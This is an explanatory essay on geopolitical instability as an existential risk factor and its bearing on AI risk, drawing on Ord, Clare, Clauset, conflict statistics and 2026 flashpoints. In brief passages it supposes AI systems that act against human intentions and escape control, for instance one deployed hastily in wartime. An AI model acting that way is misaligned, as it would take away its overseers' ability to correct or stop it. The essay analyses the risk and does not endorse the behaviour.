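# Geopolitical instability as a risk factor for civilisation, and what it means for work on AI risk

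## What does it mean to call geopolitical instability a risk factor?

Geopolitical instability is a raised chance of war, a collapse in relations between states, or political breakdown inside a major state. Researchers who study threats to civilisation usually treat it as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes one or more catastrophes more likely, even if it is not one itself. It matters for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because governments that expect to fight each other may neglect AI safety or refuse to agree on limits on the technology.

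The war in Ukraine shows how a political condition can make another danger worse. *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Russia and the United States threatened devastating retaliation and raised the readiness of their nuclear forces after Russia invaded. The last treaty limiting their arsenals was due to lapse in 2026, and they would have to negotiate a successor during a proxy war. Ord thought stockpiles, which had fallen since 1986, would most likely start to grow. The invasion therefore made nuclear war more likely, and it also made larger arsenals more likely, so that such a war could do more damage.

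### Catastrophes, hazards and factors

The usual definition of a risk factor comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. An existential risk is a risk of any of these.

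A hazard is the thing that does the harm, such as a virus or a nuclear exchange. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster agency, pairs hazards with exposure (who and what lies in the way) and vulnerability (the conditions that make people more susceptible to harm). Political conditions can affect any of the three. If two governments stop sharing health data, for example, their populations become more vulnerable to a virus, even though the virus itself is no deadlier.

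A risk factor is a situation or event that may pose no existential risk directly but either makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, paraphrasing Ord). The model comes from public health. In *Risks from great power conflicts*, Tse (2018) compared conflict between great powers to tobacco, which kills in many ways, including through lung cancer. A condition that makes catastrophe less likely is called a security factor, and Ord suggests that better education might be one.

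### Measuring a factor

How large is a given factor? In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord proposes a thought experiment. Imagine a button that guarantees no war between great powers this century and leaves the world otherwise as it is. The size of the factor is the amount by which total existential risk would fall if someone pressed it. Most factors have no such button, since nobody can reduce distrust between armed states to nothing, so a more practical version uses the lowest level that people could actually achieve:

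*contribution of a factor = probability of catastrophe at the factor's present level − probability of catastrophe at its lowest achievable level*

Both probabilities describe what would happen if someone set the factor to that level. Comparing tense decades with calm ones does not give the same answer, because a frightening new weapon can raise both tension and the risk of catastrophe. The difference between the two probabilities can also be negative, so the direction of the effect has to be investigated. If tension between states slowed the spread of a dangerous technology enough to lower the overall risk, tension would count as a security factor.

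A second measure is the effect of a small change from the present level. This is usually closer to what a funder or a diplomat needs to know, since no single project will take a factor all the way to its minimum. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose someone scores international tension from 0 to 10 and, with invented numbers, estimates the following:

| Level of tension | Probability of existential catastrophe this century |
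|---|---|
| 6 (present) | 12.0% |
| 5 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% |
| 2 (lowest achievable) | 8.0% |

Tension contributes 4 percentage points (12 minus 8), a third of the total risk. But the first step down, from level 6 to level 5, removes only 0.2 of a point. Risk might follow this pattern in reality if governments at level 5 are still too hostile to sign anything, and treaties become possible only at lower levels. The first easing of tension, such as restoring a hotline, might equally bring most of the reduction. So even when a factor contributes a lot of risk, modest work on it may not achieve much.

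The size of a risk factor also depends heavily on which dangers it affects. In the interview, Ord makes this point about "double catastrophes", in which one disaster leaves the world vulnerable to a second. He gives a natural pandemic about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and it would multiply the pandemic risk by ten, the combination would add less than 5 in 100,000 to total risk. A factor that raised a 1 in 10 risk by only a tenth of its size would add a full percentage point, more than two hundred times as much. *The Precipice* puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. If that is even roughly right, a weak link between politics and AI could matter more than a strong link between politics and a less likely danger.

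### Three forms of instability

"Instability" covers too much to be useful as a single quantity. It takes three main forms, which act on other dangers by different routes.

*Tension and war between great powers.* A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them, today mainly the United States, China, Russia and India. A great power war is direct, sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more of them. International tension is a shared expectation that conflict may be near, and it can do harm even if no war follows. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a war between great powers would probably not be an existential catastrophe. It adds that plans for safe AI may need a peaceful climate if they rely on cooperation between countries and laboratories, so worsening relations alone could spoil them.

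*Non-great-power conflict* includes civil wars, proxy wars, wars involving smaller states and conflicts with non-state groups. Such wars can be terrible for the people in them but have little effect on global risk unless they draw in larger powers. The fighting in Ukraine is in this category because only one side is a great power. It affected nuclear danger through the tension it caused between Russia and the United States.

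*Domestic breakdown* is a coup, civil war, break-up or collapse of constitutional rule inside a state. In a major state, it could leave nobody able to regulate a dangerous technology, keep an agreement with a rival or guard a stockpile, even if no foreign enemy is involved.

One form of instability can cause another. Still, a forecast that "instability will rise" is hard to use until the forecaster specifies which form, because a treaty might survive a civil war in a third country but fail after a coup in one of its signatories.

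### The dangers from AI, and causes that run the other way

Three dangers from AI come up most often in discussions of geopolitical instability. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Deliberate misuse means that people use AI to do harm on purpose, for instance to design a pathogen. In a seizure of power, a ruler, a faction or a company uses AI systems to gain or keep power that nobody can later take away. In the last two cases, the AI may do exactly what its operators ask. Estimates of "AI risk" often do not distinguish between these dangers. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) points out that Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or might also cover obedient systems used by a power-hungry actor. The distinction matters because a foreign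 war and a domestic coup may affect different dangers. Haste in wartime could lead a government to deploy a system it cannot control, while someone planning a coup may want a system that obeys perfectly.

Politics affects AI, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI also affects politics, even without human-level abilities. Several of the pathways they describe run through domestic politics. Social media companies tune their recommendation systems to hold attention, which favours content that provokes anger and makes users more polarised. Elected representatives then become less willing to compromise, so laws to deal with large dangers become harder to pass. Disinformation erodes the public trust that a pandemic response depends on. Cheap surveillance makes a repressive regime easier to sustain, and a permanent, worldwide one would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.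 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also expect competition over AI to intensify rivalry between states.

The evidence is better for the early links in these chains than for the later ones. The paper cites a good deal of research on polarisation and surveillance, but the step from a deadlocked parliament to a higher chance of existential catastrophe rests on reasoning alone. It describes the pathways without estimating how strong any of them is. It also deliberately leaves most of AI's benefits aside, so it cannot show whether AI makes politics more or less stable on balance. It does establish that AI could plausibly destabilise politics in ways that could then make AI more dangerous.

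### Why the shares do not add up

A loop of this kind makes it hard to attribute a catastrophe to one cause. Suppose AI-driven propaganda turns two governments against each other, and one of them then rushes out an AI system that escapes control. Removing either the AI or the hostility would have prevented the disaster, so all of it can be attributed to either one.

An invented example shows what this does to the totals. Let the chance of existential catastrophe this century be 10%, made up as follows:

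- 6 points from an AI disaster that happens only if two great powers distrust each other *and* a constitutional crisis has paralysed the regulator in one of them;
- 2 points from a nuclear war that distrust alone can cause;
- 2 points from causes that have nothing to do with politics.

Ending the distrust would remove 8 of the 10 points of risk in this world, and ending the constitutional crisis would remove 6. These reductions add up to 14, but ending both would remove only 8, because the AI disaster can be prevented only once. A single list with distrust at 8, AI at 6, the crisis at 6 and nuclear war at 2 would count the same six points three times. Measuring risk this way can also understate the importance of factors. If either distrust or the crisis were *enough* to cause the AI disaster, removing only one would not reduce that risk at all, and both important factors would seem to contribute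 nothing to it.

Ord accepts that the shares overlap and need not add up to the whole, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he still defends comparing one factor with one direct risk. He guesses that removing great power war would cut existential risk this century by about a tenth, far more than removing the risk from asteroids would. The comparison is sound for judging which single change would help more with everything else left as it is, but not for adding the figures together or dividing a budget in proportion to them. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers for a contest in criticising influential texts, praises the idea of risk factors but finds no clear rule in the book for combining it with the other ways of ranking risks. One person can put AI first because its probability is highest, another can put nuclear war first because it may come sooner and is also a risk factor,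 and the book gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

### Is the distinction sound in the first place?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, go further and object to how the field draws its categories. They begin by asking how much potential humanity must lose, and how permanently, before a disaster counts as existential. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and work out its potential afterwards, but Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to something they have not yet defined. They argue that, in practice, researchers fill the gap with their own values, so a long and contented future without industry can be classed as a catastrophe.

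Their second objection concerns the distinction between direct risks and risk factors. To call a risk direct, someone has to tell a story about how it could kill everyone or ruin the future, and such stories are easiest to tell where data are scarcest. Cremer and Kemp think this helps to explain why AI ranks above climate change. They think it would be better to study how hazards, vulnerabilities and human responses combine than to ask whether each hazard is "existential".

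Independent work supports both complaints. The threshold for a merely "catastrophic" risk varies widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, while Stauffer and colleagues use a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. COVID-19, with 6 to 20 million deaths by their count, meets the first threshold but falls far short of the second. Sources also differ on which risks are direct and which are indirect. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on 302 recognised hazards and picked out ten that could escalate to a global scale. International armed conflict is one of the ten, while AI appears separately, as a process that can create or amplify other hazards. Ord nearly reverses this, treating AI as the direct risk and war as the risk factor.

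These objections weaken the labels more than the subtraction. Cremer and Kemp would replace "is this an existential risk?" with the question of how much a process or event raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world. That is very close to how Ord measures a factor, and his measure works just as well if nobody decides which causes are direct. An analyst can also partly fix the vagueness about outcomes by naming the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for instance, treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment as separate endpoints, and someone could estimate how much instability contributes to each. Cremer and Kemp grant that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. People do disagree about the other endpoints, as philosophers in the field acknowledge. Greaves, for example, surveys several competing definitions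 in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

Ord also has a practical reason for focusing on specific risks. Almost every good cause has some bearing on existential risk, and Ord worries that people will use the term "risk factor" to relabel work they already wanted to do, instead of working on neglected problems where a little effort goes further. This is a fair warning for anyone who wants to count world peace as AI safety work, but it concerns how people use the idea and doesn't show that the categories are sound.

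The hardest part of the critique to answer is that risk factors are difficult to quantify. Cremer and Kemp point out that economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead. Measuring a risk factor requires estimating two probabilities of an event that has never happened, one of them for a world in which great powers get on far better than they do now.

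## Could a war or a political collapse be a civilisational catastrophe by itself?

No war has yet come close to ending civilisation. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed perhaps 9.5% over two decades, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. To cause an existential catastrophe directly, a war would have to be much worse than either, or leave behind a world that never recovered. Past wars give some guidance on how large future wars might be, because wars of different sizes occur in fairly regular proportions.

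### How large wars become

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which counts battle deaths but not civilian deaths. Half of these wars had fewer than about 8,000 battle deaths. The Second World War had 16.6 million, roughly two thousand times as many.

Sizes like these fit a power law, a rule under which probability falls by the same factor every time size grows tenfold. In symbols, the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is

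*Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α)*

Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Adding up the probabilities of all larger wars gives the chance that a war reaches *at least* size *x*, which falls as *x*^(−0.53). So a war is about 30% as likely to reach 1 million deaths as 100,000, and the same ratio holds for 100 million and 10 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the probability never drops off sharply.

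Human heights vary much less, since nobody is ten times taller than average. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, Clauset writes, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random could go a long time without meeting a giant, and might conclude that none exist.

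If the process that generates wars has not changed, Clauset calculates a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A simple count gives almost the same answer. One of the 95 wars in the dataset reached that size, and a new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century, so the chance is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42%. The figure therefore depends heavily on a single war. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used the same dataset in his book *Only the Dead*. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), a university summary of the book, reports that he put the chance of a larger war, with battle deaths exceeding 1% of humanity, at about 13% in the next hundred years.

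*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) suggests that escalation explains why a few wars grow so large better than their length or opening intensity does. It uses yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008. Length explains little. One insurgency in Ethiopia had killed about 650 people after 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949. Simulations in which wars kept their opening intensity produced too few large interstate wars, and letting the intensity change from year to year brought the results much closer to the historical pattern. Each additional year of fighting carries roughly a 10% risk that annual deaths double and a 1% risk that they rise tenfold or more.

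Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, perhaps because one country runs short of recruits or money. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states, which can conscript, raise taxes and draw in allies. This evidence is limited, because the data contain only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year, and the simulated interstate wars matched history best after the team had multiplied opening casualties by 20 and let intensity change twice a year.

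### Does the pattern extend to extinction?

Braumoeller's fitted curve gives any single war a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War and about a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing 8 billion people in battle. With 50 wars in a century, the second figure implies a 1.5% chance of extinction. But such a war would be more than 100 times larger than any in the data, and researchers disagree about whether the curve is informative about wars that large.

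Curves other than a power law also fit the data on past wars. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, reviewed the literature with Rani Martin and found seven works that fitted a power law to war deaths. All seven judged the fit plausible, but only two tested alternatives, and both found that other distributions fitted too. A lognormal curve, for example, can look much like a power law over the range of past wars but give much lower probabilities for larger ones.

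A power law with α below 2 also has no finite average, which makes no sense for deaths, since a war cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their calculation. They took 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years and scaled the deaths to the modern population. They stretched the top of the scale until the limit became infinite, fitted the tail with standard tools for extreme events, and converted the result back. They estimated that the true average is finite but at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts, so simply averaging past wars underestimates the danger. However, no conflict in their data killed more than 19% of humanity, so the shape of the curve between 19% and 100% remains an assumption.

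The lowest estimates come from Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?* Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to annual war deaths as a share of world population. The median result was an annual extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion. The best-fitting power law gave 0.012% a year, roughly two billion times higher. Grilo argues that power laws often overestimate extreme events because the tail usually starts to fall faster. For example, a power law makes the step from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion, which is impossible, exactly as likely as the step from 800 million to 8 billion.

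Clare replied that his earlier estimates had been too high but that Grilo had gone much too far the other way. Grilo's figure amounts to one extinction-level war every 15 trillion years, about a thousand times the age of the universe, in a world with about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo answered that the figure was not his best guess about the risk, and that he had not meant it as a starting point for formal updating, though he saw some merit in using it that way. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo repeated the exercise with conflicts since 1400 and still did not think the historical record supported a meaningful risk.

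Much of this disagreement is about how to combine models. In one comparison, 33 of Grilo's curves gave a risk of practically zero and another gave 0.02% a year. The median of the 34 is practically zero, while the mean is about 6 in a million, almost entirely because of that one curve. Grilo thinks a single outlier should not have so much influence. But the number of curves in a software library doesn't affect how likely each one is to be true, so the median is hard to interpret too. It would be better to weight each curve by how well it reflects the way wars grow, but nobody has yet done this convincingly.

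History may also be a poor guide because war has changed. About a third of the wars in the dataset began before 1900, when armies could not have killed everyone. Nuclear weapons removed at least part of that limit, and engineered pathogens might remove more. Counting only battle deaths also makes an extinction-level war look rarer than it is, because 4 billion battle deaths would be enough if one civilian died for every soldier. However, supplying and commanding a war on that scale would be extremely difficult, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop. Clare and Martin found no technological reason why wars could not grow large enough to cause extinction, but they also found no evidence that wars would escalate that far.

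### Pathways from war to catastrophe

In 2022, Clare had instead modelled separate routes from great power war to existential catastrophe, assigning a probability to each step. He put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, starting from how often such wars have happened. He put the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at 10%.

A large nuclear exchange would kill tens of millions of people within hours. The greater threat to survivors is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise that high and how long it would stay there. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether humanity could survive a collapse, estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia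 would cause a severe nuclear winter. She took the main climate studies at face value. Clare lowered her estimate to about 5% because those studies are disputed.

A severe nuclear winter could also kill billions without killing everyone. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if 1,000 or more warheads exploded, but a 2% chance of extinction on a similar question. Clare and Martin thought the first number looked too high, and few people had made forecasts. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next century at about 0.01%, perhaps half of it from a major conflict.

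*New weapons.* Almost all the risk in Clare's model comes from weapons that do not exist yet, which could include some uses of AI. He reasons that physicists and generals in the early 1930s could not have predicted the atomic bomb, so people today may be unable to picture its successor. Few leaders would knowingly use a weapon that could kill their own population, but a losing army might deploy one it has not tested properly, or the effects might spread further than expected. To deter enemies, a government might also build a device that would destroy the world, and make its use automatic so that the threat is believed.

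Clare gives a range for each step. The table shows those ranges with a single illustrative value chosen from each.

| Step | With a great power war | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| States develop a transformative weapon | over 50% (use 0.6) | over 50% (use 0.6) |
| Someone deploys it | 30–70% (use 0.5) | 5–30% (use 0.15) |
| Its deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.5–25% (use 0.05) | 0.1–15% (use 0.02) |
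| All three happen | 1.5% | 0.18% |

War raises the risk by 1.32 percentage points, from 0.18% to 1.5%. The chance of war is 35%, so the possibility of war adds 0.35 × 1.32, or about 0.46 percentage points, to total risk by 2100.

Clare's own total is higher because he used the full ranges in his calculation, and the ranges are skewed. The chance that deployment leads to catastrophe in wartime might be 5%, but it could be 20 points higher and at most 5 points lower. If it is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 25%, the average is 10.3%, about twice the middle value. If the peacetime figure is equally likely to be 0.4%, 2% or 10%, its average also doubles, and the risk that war adds rises from 0.46 to 0.95 of a point. The total would rise further if the steps were correlated, for example if the deadliest weapons were also the ones that desperate armies were most likely to use. A reader who accepts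 all of Clare's middle values but thinks a 25% chance of catastrophe is absurd should therefore reach a much lower estimate than Clare's.

*A victor could lock in its values.* The winners of large wars often shape what comes after. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for instance, are the main Allied powers of 1945. Past empires eventually lost power through revolts, succession struggles or defeat. A future empire might use automated surveillance to stop revolts before they began, and it might also avoid succession struggles if its rulers lived indefinitely or were not human. Clare gives a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world after a great power war, and a 1% chance that its rule is then permanent. Together, these imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent global totalitarian rule if such a war happens.

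The estimate depends heavily on these two guesses. If both were 10%, the risk would be 1% given a war and about 0.35% overall, not far below the illustrative figure for new weapons. This route could also change which policies are desirable. A democracy that cut its military budget to calm a rival would make war less likely, but it would also make a dictatorship more likely to win if war broke out. The political effects of a war can also be good. 80,000 Hours notes that the Second World War ended with fascism defeated and democracy spreading.

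A war might leave humanity alive but too weak to survive the next pandemic or famine. Clare puts the chance of this at about 1 in 10,000 if a war occurs. He thinks disasters large enough to kill the survivors are rare, and that the period of weakness would probably last closer to a hundred years than a thousand.

### How much the total tells us

Clare estimated a 1 to 2% chance of existential disaster from great power war by 2100. Ord put total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and guessed that great power war accounts for about a tenth of it, which gives a similar figure of about 1.7 percentage points. But Ord's guess covers every effect of great power war, while Clare added up particular routes to disaster. Clare also knew Ord's figure when he published, so the two estimates are not independent. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out, Ord warned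 readers that his numbers are meant to be right only to an order of magnitude.

Clare's later estimate for 80,000 Hours ran from 0.05% to 2% over the next century. The top of the range is the same as in his earlier estimate, but the bottom is twenty times lower. For the low estimate of extinction risk, he assumed that conventional war, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI and other future weapons each contribute about 0.005%, or 0.025% together. For the high estimate, he used 1%, somewhat below the figure from Braumoeller's curve. He then roughly doubled both to allow for wars that damage the long-term future without killing everyone. He described the result as a best guess with serious weaknesses.

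The 2022 model also leaves out tension short of war. Clare thought it could make states less willing to cooperate and more willing to rush dangerous technology, but could also lead them to build better defences. Rivals might also adopt different policies, and so not all make the same mistake. He was too unsure of the net effect to estimate it. The omission is large because great powers can be hostile for decades without fighting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union were, and the model misses any harm done in that time.

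Several of the academics Clare consulted objected that the model runs in one direction, from war to weapons to catastrophe, with no feedback. A new weapon can frighten a rival, the rival's response can make war more likely, and the fear of war can speed up work on the next weapon. They also pointed out that smaller countries hardly appear in the model, although a regional crisis in the Balkans set off the First World War. Adding these links would not necessarily raise the total risk, because some feedback reduces it. For example, the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up a direct line of communication.

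### When a nuclear-armed state breaks up

A state can also collapse without a great power war, and this would be most dangerous if the state had weapons of mass destruction. This has happened once, when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 with close to 30,000 nuclear warheads. A few months earlier, during a failed coup, plotters cut off President Gorbachev's communications, including the equipment he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. After the break-up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. Moscow kept the launch codes, but Ukraine had physical custody of its warheads and might in time have managed to bypass the locks that required them.

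The Russian military had brought the smaller battlefield nuclear weapons back to Russia by May 1992. Removing the long-range warheads took longer and required negotiation. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect the borders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had agreed to give the weapons up. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

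Outside help made a difference, though not at every stage. In late 1991 the US Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that allowed the government to spend up to $400 million of defence money on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The battlefield weapons were back in Russia before the United States had spent much of this money, so the Russian military deserves most of the credit for that step. American funds mattered more later, when they paid for safer transport and storage, the destruction of missiles and silos, and civilian work for weapons scientists. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. The United States also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, diluted for use in power stations, which gave Russia a financial reason to look after it.

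After the Soviet Union collapsed, a worker at a Russian laboratory stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, and Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms in Prague in 1994. There is no confirmed case of a stolen warhead. The collapse was a disaster for many people, and life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1991 and 1994. But it did not threaten civilisation, and the number of states with nuclear weapons did not grow.

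One good outcome is weak evidence about the next case. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that break-ups of this kind go badly 10% or 50% of the time. Before 1991, they should put the chance of a bad result at 30%. After seeing one good result, they should lower it only to 24%.

The Soviet case also had unusual advantages. Russia was the obvious successor, central command over the nuclear weapons survived, and the largest republics separated along existing borders without fighting each other. The United States, the former enemy, was rich and wanted to help. Yugoslavia, by contrast, broke up in a series of wars during the same years. A future successor state might also decide to keep its weapons, because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 despite the promises it made in Budapest.

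If the break-up of a large state did turn violent, the death toll would be very hard to predict. Clauset and colleagues simulated hypothetical civil wars beginning in 2025 or 2060. The most common result was around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria, but most results fell between 1,000 and 1 million. The simulations based the initial death toll on population size and did not account for nuclear weapons. They also assumed that very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, and the team suggests that foreign support for the rebels can weaken that tendency. A great power's rivals would have strong reasons to intervene in its civil war.

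### Would the survivors recover?

If a war or a collapse did destroy the systems that keep modern societies running, the long-term damage would depend on whether people could rebuild. Rodriguez concluded that such a collapse would be unlikely to lead fairly directly to extinction, even after enormous losses. In one of her cases, 99.99% of people die and 800,000 survive. If the survivors live in 80 separate groups and each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. With 800 groups that each have a 99% chance of dying out, it is about 1 in 3,100.

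This calculation works only if the groups survive or die out independently. A long nuclear winter or a pathogen that persists in animals would threaten all of them at once. If the same cause decided every group's fate, the 80 groups would have a 90% chance of dying out together. The true probability lies between 90% and the figure for independent groups. It would be closer to the independent figure if the groups lived on different continents, with different climates and food supplies.

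Some evidence on rebuilding is encouraging. Western Europe recovered within years of the Second World War, and economists found no lasting difference in poverty between heavily bombed districts of Vietnam and others by 2002. But in both cases, survivors could get help from and trade with places the war had not ruined. 80,000 Hours expects that humanity would eventually restore industrial civilisation after a much larger war, but says this could take a very long time and might cost tens of trillions of dollars, with few intact economies left to pay.

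Rodriguez's analysis also leaves out less direct routes to disaster. Survivors might stagnate for centuries until something else killed them, or rebuild their industry under a brutal government that never fell. When a reader pointed this out, Clare agreed that he had relied too heavily on her figures. He had also assumed that the dangerous period in which humanity develops powerful technologies would pause during a recovery. If it did not, people might have to make decisions about those technologies while their governments were still weak and former enemies still distrusted each other.

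## How unstable is the world, and how likely is a great power war?

In 2025 there were 65 armed conflicts with a government on at least one side, the most in any year since records began in 1946. This figure, reported by Uppsala University in 2026, is from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the Swedish research group that keeps the best-known count. Eight of the conflicts were between states, also a record, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people during the year.

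None of the eight was a war between great powers, though Russia, India and the United States all fought other states that year. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which analyses the same data, lists fighting between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, along with several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

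### What the count measures

UCDP records a state-based conflict when a government and an organised opponent fight over territory or control of the government, and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. The threshold applies to each pair of opponents, so a government that fights two rebel groups, with 20 deaths in each fight, does not appear in the data. A conflict becomes a war at 1,000 battle deaths. Thirteen reached that level in 2025, the most since 1992.

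A border clash with 25 deaths adds as much to the total of 65 conflicts as the war in Ukraine, where UCDP recorded at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths worldwide. The 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, and Myanmar and Israel had five each.

The death toll includes about 76,500 people killed in deliberate attacks on civilians, most of them in Sudan, where a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher and massacred its inhabitants. Another 14,500 died in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. That leaves about 153,600 deaths in conflicts that involved a state. Published totals differ slightly, and *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000. Uppsala calls 2025 the second bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, while PRIO calls it the third deadliest since 1989. Both can be right, because only PRIO's period includes 1994.

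These numbers are a poor guide to the risk of great power war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it, as 80,000 Hours recounts. The pilot turned back before the fighters met. American and Soviet forces killed far fewer than 25 of each other's people that year, so by UCDP's definition the two countries had no conflict. There are also many more states now than in 1946, so more governments can face a civil war.

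The rise in conflicts between states is more worrying than the rise in the total, because such wars can draw in allies. Shawn Davies, an analyst at UCDP, sees this as a sign of increased international tension. But there were only eight such conflicts, and several were part of one regional conflict in the Middle East.

### Flashpoints in late 2026

The United States and Iran are at war, though the fighting is less intense than at the start. A fragile ceasefire was in place in October. President Trump said on 8 October that he would not order new strikes before the midterm elections on 3 November, and officials expected a third aircraft carrier and about 9,000 troops to reach the Middle East by the end of the month (Frances, *US Iran Polymarket Odds*). The Senate voted 51 to 48 on 19 November against a resolution to withdraw American forces, and Axios reported the next day that American envoys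 had met Qatari mediators in Berlin (The Rio Times, *Iran Ceasefire Odds Rise to 84.5%*, 2026). On 1 December, Trump told reporters that the United States was not looking for an agreement. ABC News reported that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes (cited in The Rio Times, *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall to 74.8%*).

Iran is not a great power, so this war would become a great power war only if Russia or China joined the fighting against the United States. It may still affect the risk elsewhere, since aircraft carriers sent to the Middle East are unavailable in the western Pacific.

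Russia's invasion of Ukraine remained the world's deadliest war in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked more than 600 foreign policy experts which conflicts were likely to start or worsen in 2026. They judged five scenarios both highly likely and very important for American interests, including intensified attacks in the Russia–Ukraine war. The experts also warned of a crisis between China and Taiwan, but it was not among the five.

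China claims Taiwan, which governs itself, and the United States might defend it. Recent pressure has come partly from China's coastguard. In August 2026, Continuum Economics' *Taiwan* put the chance of a full quarantine of Taiwan's shipping in 2027–28 at 20%, up from 10–15%. In a quarantine, coastguard ships would control traffic to the island, which China could describe as law enforcement, whereas a blockade would be an act of war. Continuum Economics thought China would more likely than not take smaller steps that went beyond the radio requests its coastguard had already made to ships.

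A Chinese invasion of Taiwan looks less imminent. In January 2026, China detained General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs its armed forces. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argued in March that his successors would need a few years to set up the joint training needed for a blockade or a landing. According to an assessment quoted by Improve the News in April, China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. But ICDS also warned that China's rulers have gone to war unprepared before.

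### Has major war become less likely?

Great powers last fought each other directly in Korea, where Chinese and American troops were at war until 1953. Historians often call the period since 1945 the Long Peace. Researchers disagree about whether the risk of a major war has fallen or the world has been lucky.

Bear Braumoeller argued that the underlying risk of war has not clearly changed. He measured how often pairs of states that were close enough or powerful enough to fight used force against each other. The typical rate during the Cold War was higher than in any other period since 1800 except the world wars. It fell around the end of the Cold War, but only to about the level of the late 1800s. The basic conditions for war also remain, since states still compete without a world government to settle their disputes and their leaders still make mistakes.

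The early part of this record is incomplete, which could hide a decline in the rate of war. For the 19th century, the Correlates of War dataset includes only states with senior diplomats in Britain and France. It lists 23 states in 1816, all European except the United States and Turkey, while another dataset with looser rules lists 135. Braumoeller therefore compared Europe in an unusually calm period with the whole world in a later one. If wars outside Europe were common in the early 1800s, the worldwide rate may have fallen a good deal since then.

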